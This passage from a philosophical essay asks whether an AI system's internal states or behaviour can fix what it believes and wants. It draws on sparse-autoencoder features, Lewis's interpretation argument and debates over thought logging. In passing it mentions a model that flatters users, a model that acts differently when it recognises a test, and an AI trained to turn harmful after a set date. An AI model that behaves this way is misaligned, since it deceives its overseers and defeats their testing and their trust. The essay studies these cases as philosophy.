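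Other methods have related problems. Researchers edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised tourists to fly to Rome to see it. But when asked what tower Rome has, it did not mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit changed something narrower than a human belief. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many simpler features, need no labels in advance. Anthropic researchers used one in 2024 to extract up to 34 million features from a Claude model, of which just under half seemed interpretable. One was active when the model flattered its user. Chalmers points out that this feature might mark a goal of flattering people, or only a habit that the model does not represent internally.

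Research on planning has found the internal states that look most like goals. When a language model sees a few examples of a task, it can form a *function vector*, a pattern that represents the task and causes the model to perform it. Researchers have also found that a model writing a couplet selects a rhyme word well before it reaches the end of the line. Iwan Williams compared these states with human intentions and found that, like intentions, they are abstract, concern later outcomes and help bring those outcomes about. He was less sure that they involve commitment, because a rhyme word that the model had not chosen still influenced the line.

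Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but the evidence that they have desires is inconclusive. On many theories, a desire is partly a disposition to act, so even a complete list of a model's representations would not be enough to show that it has desires.

### The objection that internal findings need behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this difficulty is general. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention, then check which list an internal state satisfies. The list for belief might require that the state is usually accurate, coheres with other such states, appears across many subjects and guides what the system does. Friedman and Duede object that quite different states can satisfy the same list, and that researchers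 can tell them apart only by observing the system in varied circumstances.

The main example is *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A cautious robot might plan its route as though aisle 9 were blocked, although it gives this only a 10 percent chance, because hitting a pallet would be so damaging. The internal state "aisle 9 is blocked" would guide its route and fit with its other plans, and a probe could easily classify it as a belief. An experimenter would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately to tell which it is. A belief should change only with the evidence, while an acceptance also depends on the stakes. An engineer who mistook an acceptance for a belief would count some of the robot's values among its beliefs.

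Probes for truth have a similar weakness. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting what experts widely believe, since most training examples that are true are also widely believed by experts. Friedman and Duede compare the whole approach to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would not show anyone that birds fly. They prefer to start with what language models do across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

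They are right that a pattern of activity doesn't show by itself what it means, but that doesn't mean behavior alone can settle what a system wants. In the case of the two robots, every rival explanation fits the same behavior, and a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it, a problem that Friedman and Duede acknowledge. The best reply is that researchers can use behavior to establish what an internal state means, then rely on that state where behavior doesn't distinguish between explanations. For example, they could vary evidence and stakes until they were confident that a pattern was the robot's belief about the charger, then read the pattern at the fork where both explanations predict a left turn. This assumes that the pattern means the same thing there, which more experiments can make likely but not certain.

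Researchers who edit a network's activity and watch what it does are also studying behavior, under conditions that no prompt could create. Friedman and Duede accept that such tools may produce important results, and deny only that these are the largest part of the story. On that reading, the disagreement is mostly about where researchers should spend their time.

### Whether all the physical facts would be enough

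Suppose an interpreter knew every physical fact about a system and its surroundings, including what the system would do in any circumstances. The surroundings matter because, on many theories, what a thought is about depends on what the thinker has interacted with. For example, two robots with identical software in different buildings would each be thinking about the charger in their own building.

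Even if two systems alike in every physical respect must want the same things, the physical facts may not settle what either one wants. Byrne's *Interpretivism* shows why, using belief as the example. If the facts leave it open whether a person believes something, an ideal interpreter should say that it is indeterminate whether that person believes it, and should say the same of a perfect physical duplicate.

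David Lewis argued in a 1983 article on universals that if causes and effects were the only constraint, this would be everybody's situation. His argument uses the principle of fit, on which probabilities and utilities must make sense of what an agent would do after any possible evidence. It runs as follows:

1. An interpretation gives a probability $P(w)$ and a utility $U(w)$ to every possible world $w$. A world is a complete way for things to be, including everything the agent never observes.
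2. Two worlds are *equivalent* if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both.
3. Whether an interpretation fits depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average utility within the group.
4. Any ordinary world is equivalent to some dreadful ones, in which things go horribly wrong wherever the agent isn't looking.
5. An interpreter can therefore exchange the numbers of an ordinary world and a dreadful one in the same group, and the new interpretation will fit exactly as well as the old.

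The third step carries the argument. Let $[b,e]$ be the set of worlds in which the agent receives evidence $e$ and responds with behavior $b$. The expected utility of $b$ is then

$$EU(b\mid e)=\frac{\sum_{w\in[b,e]}P(w)\,U(w)}{\sum_{w\in[b,e]}P(w)}$$

Equivalent worlds are either all in this set or all outside it, so swapping their numbers only changes the order in which the interpreter adds them up.

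Suppose a robot turns left to charge. In some worlds, turning left also trips a faulty pump and floods a warehouse in another city, and the robot never finds out. The table gives an ordinary interpretation of the robot and a perverse one made by swapping the rows.

| After the left turn, the other warehouse | Ordinary probability | Ordinary utility | Perverse probability | Perverse utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
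| Stays dry | 0.49 | 1 | 0.01 | −9 |
| Floods, unknown to the robot | 0.01 | −9 | 0.49 | 1 |

Under both interpretations, turning left has a total probability of 0.5 and an average utility of 0.8. But under the perverse interpretation, the robot is 98 percent sure that turning left causes a flood, and it considers the flood a good outcome.

Asking an AI what it wants doesn't help, because its answer also has to be interpreted. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wanted soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. She says she wanted ordinary soup, but perhaps she thinks "ordinary soup" is the name for the kangaroo kind.

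Examining the robot's internal states helps less than one might expect. Engineers may find the state that leads to left turns, but that state is defined by its causes and effects, and the perverse interpretation can fit those too. One could reply that the robot has no internal state that tracks floods in other cities, and so can't have beliefs about them. That reply has some force against Lewis's version, which assigns contents to an agent's whole system of beliefs and desires at once rather than part by part. But an interpreter who does work part by part still has to explain why a pattern means "charger" and not "charger, with a flood somewhere out of sight", when both would have triggered it on exactly the same occasions. Lewis called the simplifications in his model dire. He left out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of anyone's logic, and could only conjecture that his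 conclusion would hold once they were restored.

### Natural contents and intelligible desires

Lewis showed that fit alone allows perverse interpretations, so he added a constraint on the contents themselves. Some properties are more *natural* than others, in that the things that have them really are alike. Green is more natural than *grue*, which applies to things that are green if somebody examines them before a certain date and otherwise blue. Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns more natural contents. On that interpretation, people expect unexamined emeralds to be green, not grue.

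This is only a presumption, and behavior can override it. Lewis thought someone could intend to follow a contrived arithmetic rule that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 for large ones, but only if they did or thought something that made addition a bad fit. Otherwise, they would count as intending to add. An AI trained to be helpful until a certain date and harmful afterward would meet that condition, because an interpretation also has to fit what the AI would do after the date.

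Requiring desires to have natural contents does not rule out every strange desire. Mary's order would also make sense if she craved a saucer of mud, a desire Lewis found unintelligible, and believed that ordering soup was the way to get one. As Schwarz observes, mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. A presumption about what people want rules out the craving instead. Schwarz suspects that such presumptions could be enough without a requirement of naturalness, since a desire for soup that becomes a kangaroo is even more unusual than a desire for mud. He also doubts that everyday psychology treats physics as the final authority on what people think about, as it roughly would if physicists discover which properties are natural.

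Elliott agrees that later philosophers have overemphasized naturalness. It was only one of Lewis's principles of humanity, and Elliott considers it inessential. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* also argues against the usual reading of Lewis.

J. R. G. Williams has questioned whether naturalness could pick out the right interpretation in any case. He constructs an interpretation of a language in which the words refer to numbers, and argues that Lewis's comparison doesn't show these referents to be less natural than the ordinary ones. Schwarz thinks Lewis would have excluded such interpretations well before comparing naturalness, because thoughts have to fit what a person perceives and does. For example, if a state appears when a robot sees a charger and makes the robot move toward chargers, it is unlikely to be a thought about the number 17.

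Internal evidence is most useful in another of Williams's cases, which Elliott discusses. An *option-fatalist* is always certain that the action she takes is the only one possible, so whatever she wants, she is doing the best she thinks she can. A robot's route would likewise be compatible with any goal if the robot believed at every fork that it could only go the way it went. Elliott answers that reasonable starting beliefs and a normal history of evidence would not lead anybody to think this. If a neural network controls the robot, engineers could also check whether it calculates a value for the right turn before going left, which would be odd if it considered that turn impossible.

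### Naturalness and short programs

Naturalness resembles the simplicity prior. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, Lewis measured how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, so both rules favor what takes fewer words to state. But a simplicity prior depends on the choice of language. In a language with a basic word for "grue" and none for "green", "green" would need the longer definition. Lewis avoids this problem by holding that the world determines the basic vocabulary. However, nobody has written a definition of "charger" in the terms of fundamental physics, so we don't know how long it would be.

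The two rules also measure different things. A simplicity prior measures a whole explanation, planner and reward together, while naturalness measures only what the agent is taken to think about or want. Naturalness therefore counts against the degenerate explanation that a robot "wants whatever it does", a very unnatural desire because defining its content means listing every turn the robot would make. The simplicity prior doesn't count against this explanation, which as a whole is nearly as short as any. Naturalness doesn't help rule out reversed goals, since avoiding chargers is about as natural a thing to want as reaching them, and it doesn't favor the depot over the charger.

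A simplicity prior is an assumption about which explanation is likely to be true, and it may be wrong about a particular system. Lewis's presumption differs because he thought that being more natural than the other candidates is part of what makes something the content of a desire. On his view, there is no hidden fact that the robot really wants distant floods.

### Which kinds of indeterminacy matter

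Other philosophers have been more willing to leave the question open. Byrne notes that Davidson and Dennett both accepted versions of Quine's thesis that the facts sometimes fail to settle what a person believes. Davidson held that there is nothing to learn about a speaker's beliefs beyond what a fully informed interpreter could know, so on his view, if two interpretations fit everything such an interpreter knows, no further fact can decide between them. Even Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, accepted some indeterminacy, which he attributed to our not having decided exactly what our words mean. It may be neither true nor false that you love someone, but true that you are in a mixed state of mind that is hard to describe. A network whose training has blended its beliefs with its goals might be in such a state.

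*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this point to object to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no single sequence of thoughts for a log to record, and the log's contents will depend on choices its designers made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the tradition of Davidson and Quine or defend stricter constraints. Giving up that tradition is not enough by itself, because Lewis ran into the same problem even though he let his interpreter use every physical fact. So we need stricter constraints, and how strict they must be depends on what the log is for.

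| Rival descriptions | Same behavior on all possible evidence? | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same utilities on two different scales | Yes | Nothing |
| Wants to charge, or wants to charge and cause floods it never learns of | Yes | Giving the inferred goal to another system |
| Robot 1 or Robot 2 | Yes | Overwriting the robot's probabilities, if it stores them separately |
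| Depot-seeker with a correct map, or charger-seeker with a swapped one | No | Correcting the map |

The choice of scale is always harmless. Attributing a desire for floods to the robot is harmless only as long as engineers just want to predict this robot, since both descriptions give the same answer in every situation it could meet. If somebody copies the inferred goal into a new system that can see the other warehouse, the difference matters. With the perverse utilities, a flood is worth 1 to the new system and a dry floor −9, so it would try to cause floods. Engineers who trust the copied goal are therefore presuming that it is an ordinary one, whether or not they notice.

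Whether internal states settle what Robots 1 and 2 want depends on how the network is built. If it stores only the products of probability and value, there may be no fact about which robot it is, in which case the engineers can't misidentify it. If it stores the factors separately, overwriting the probabilities will make the two robots act differently, and engineers relying on a log that mixed them up would predict the wrong behavior.

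The physical facts determine whether the robot at the fork is the depot-seeker or the charger-seeker, because the two respond differently to a corrected map. An observer who can't tell which one it is only lacks information. Logging the difference as a matter of interpretation would not help the person deciding whether to fix the map or retrain the robot.
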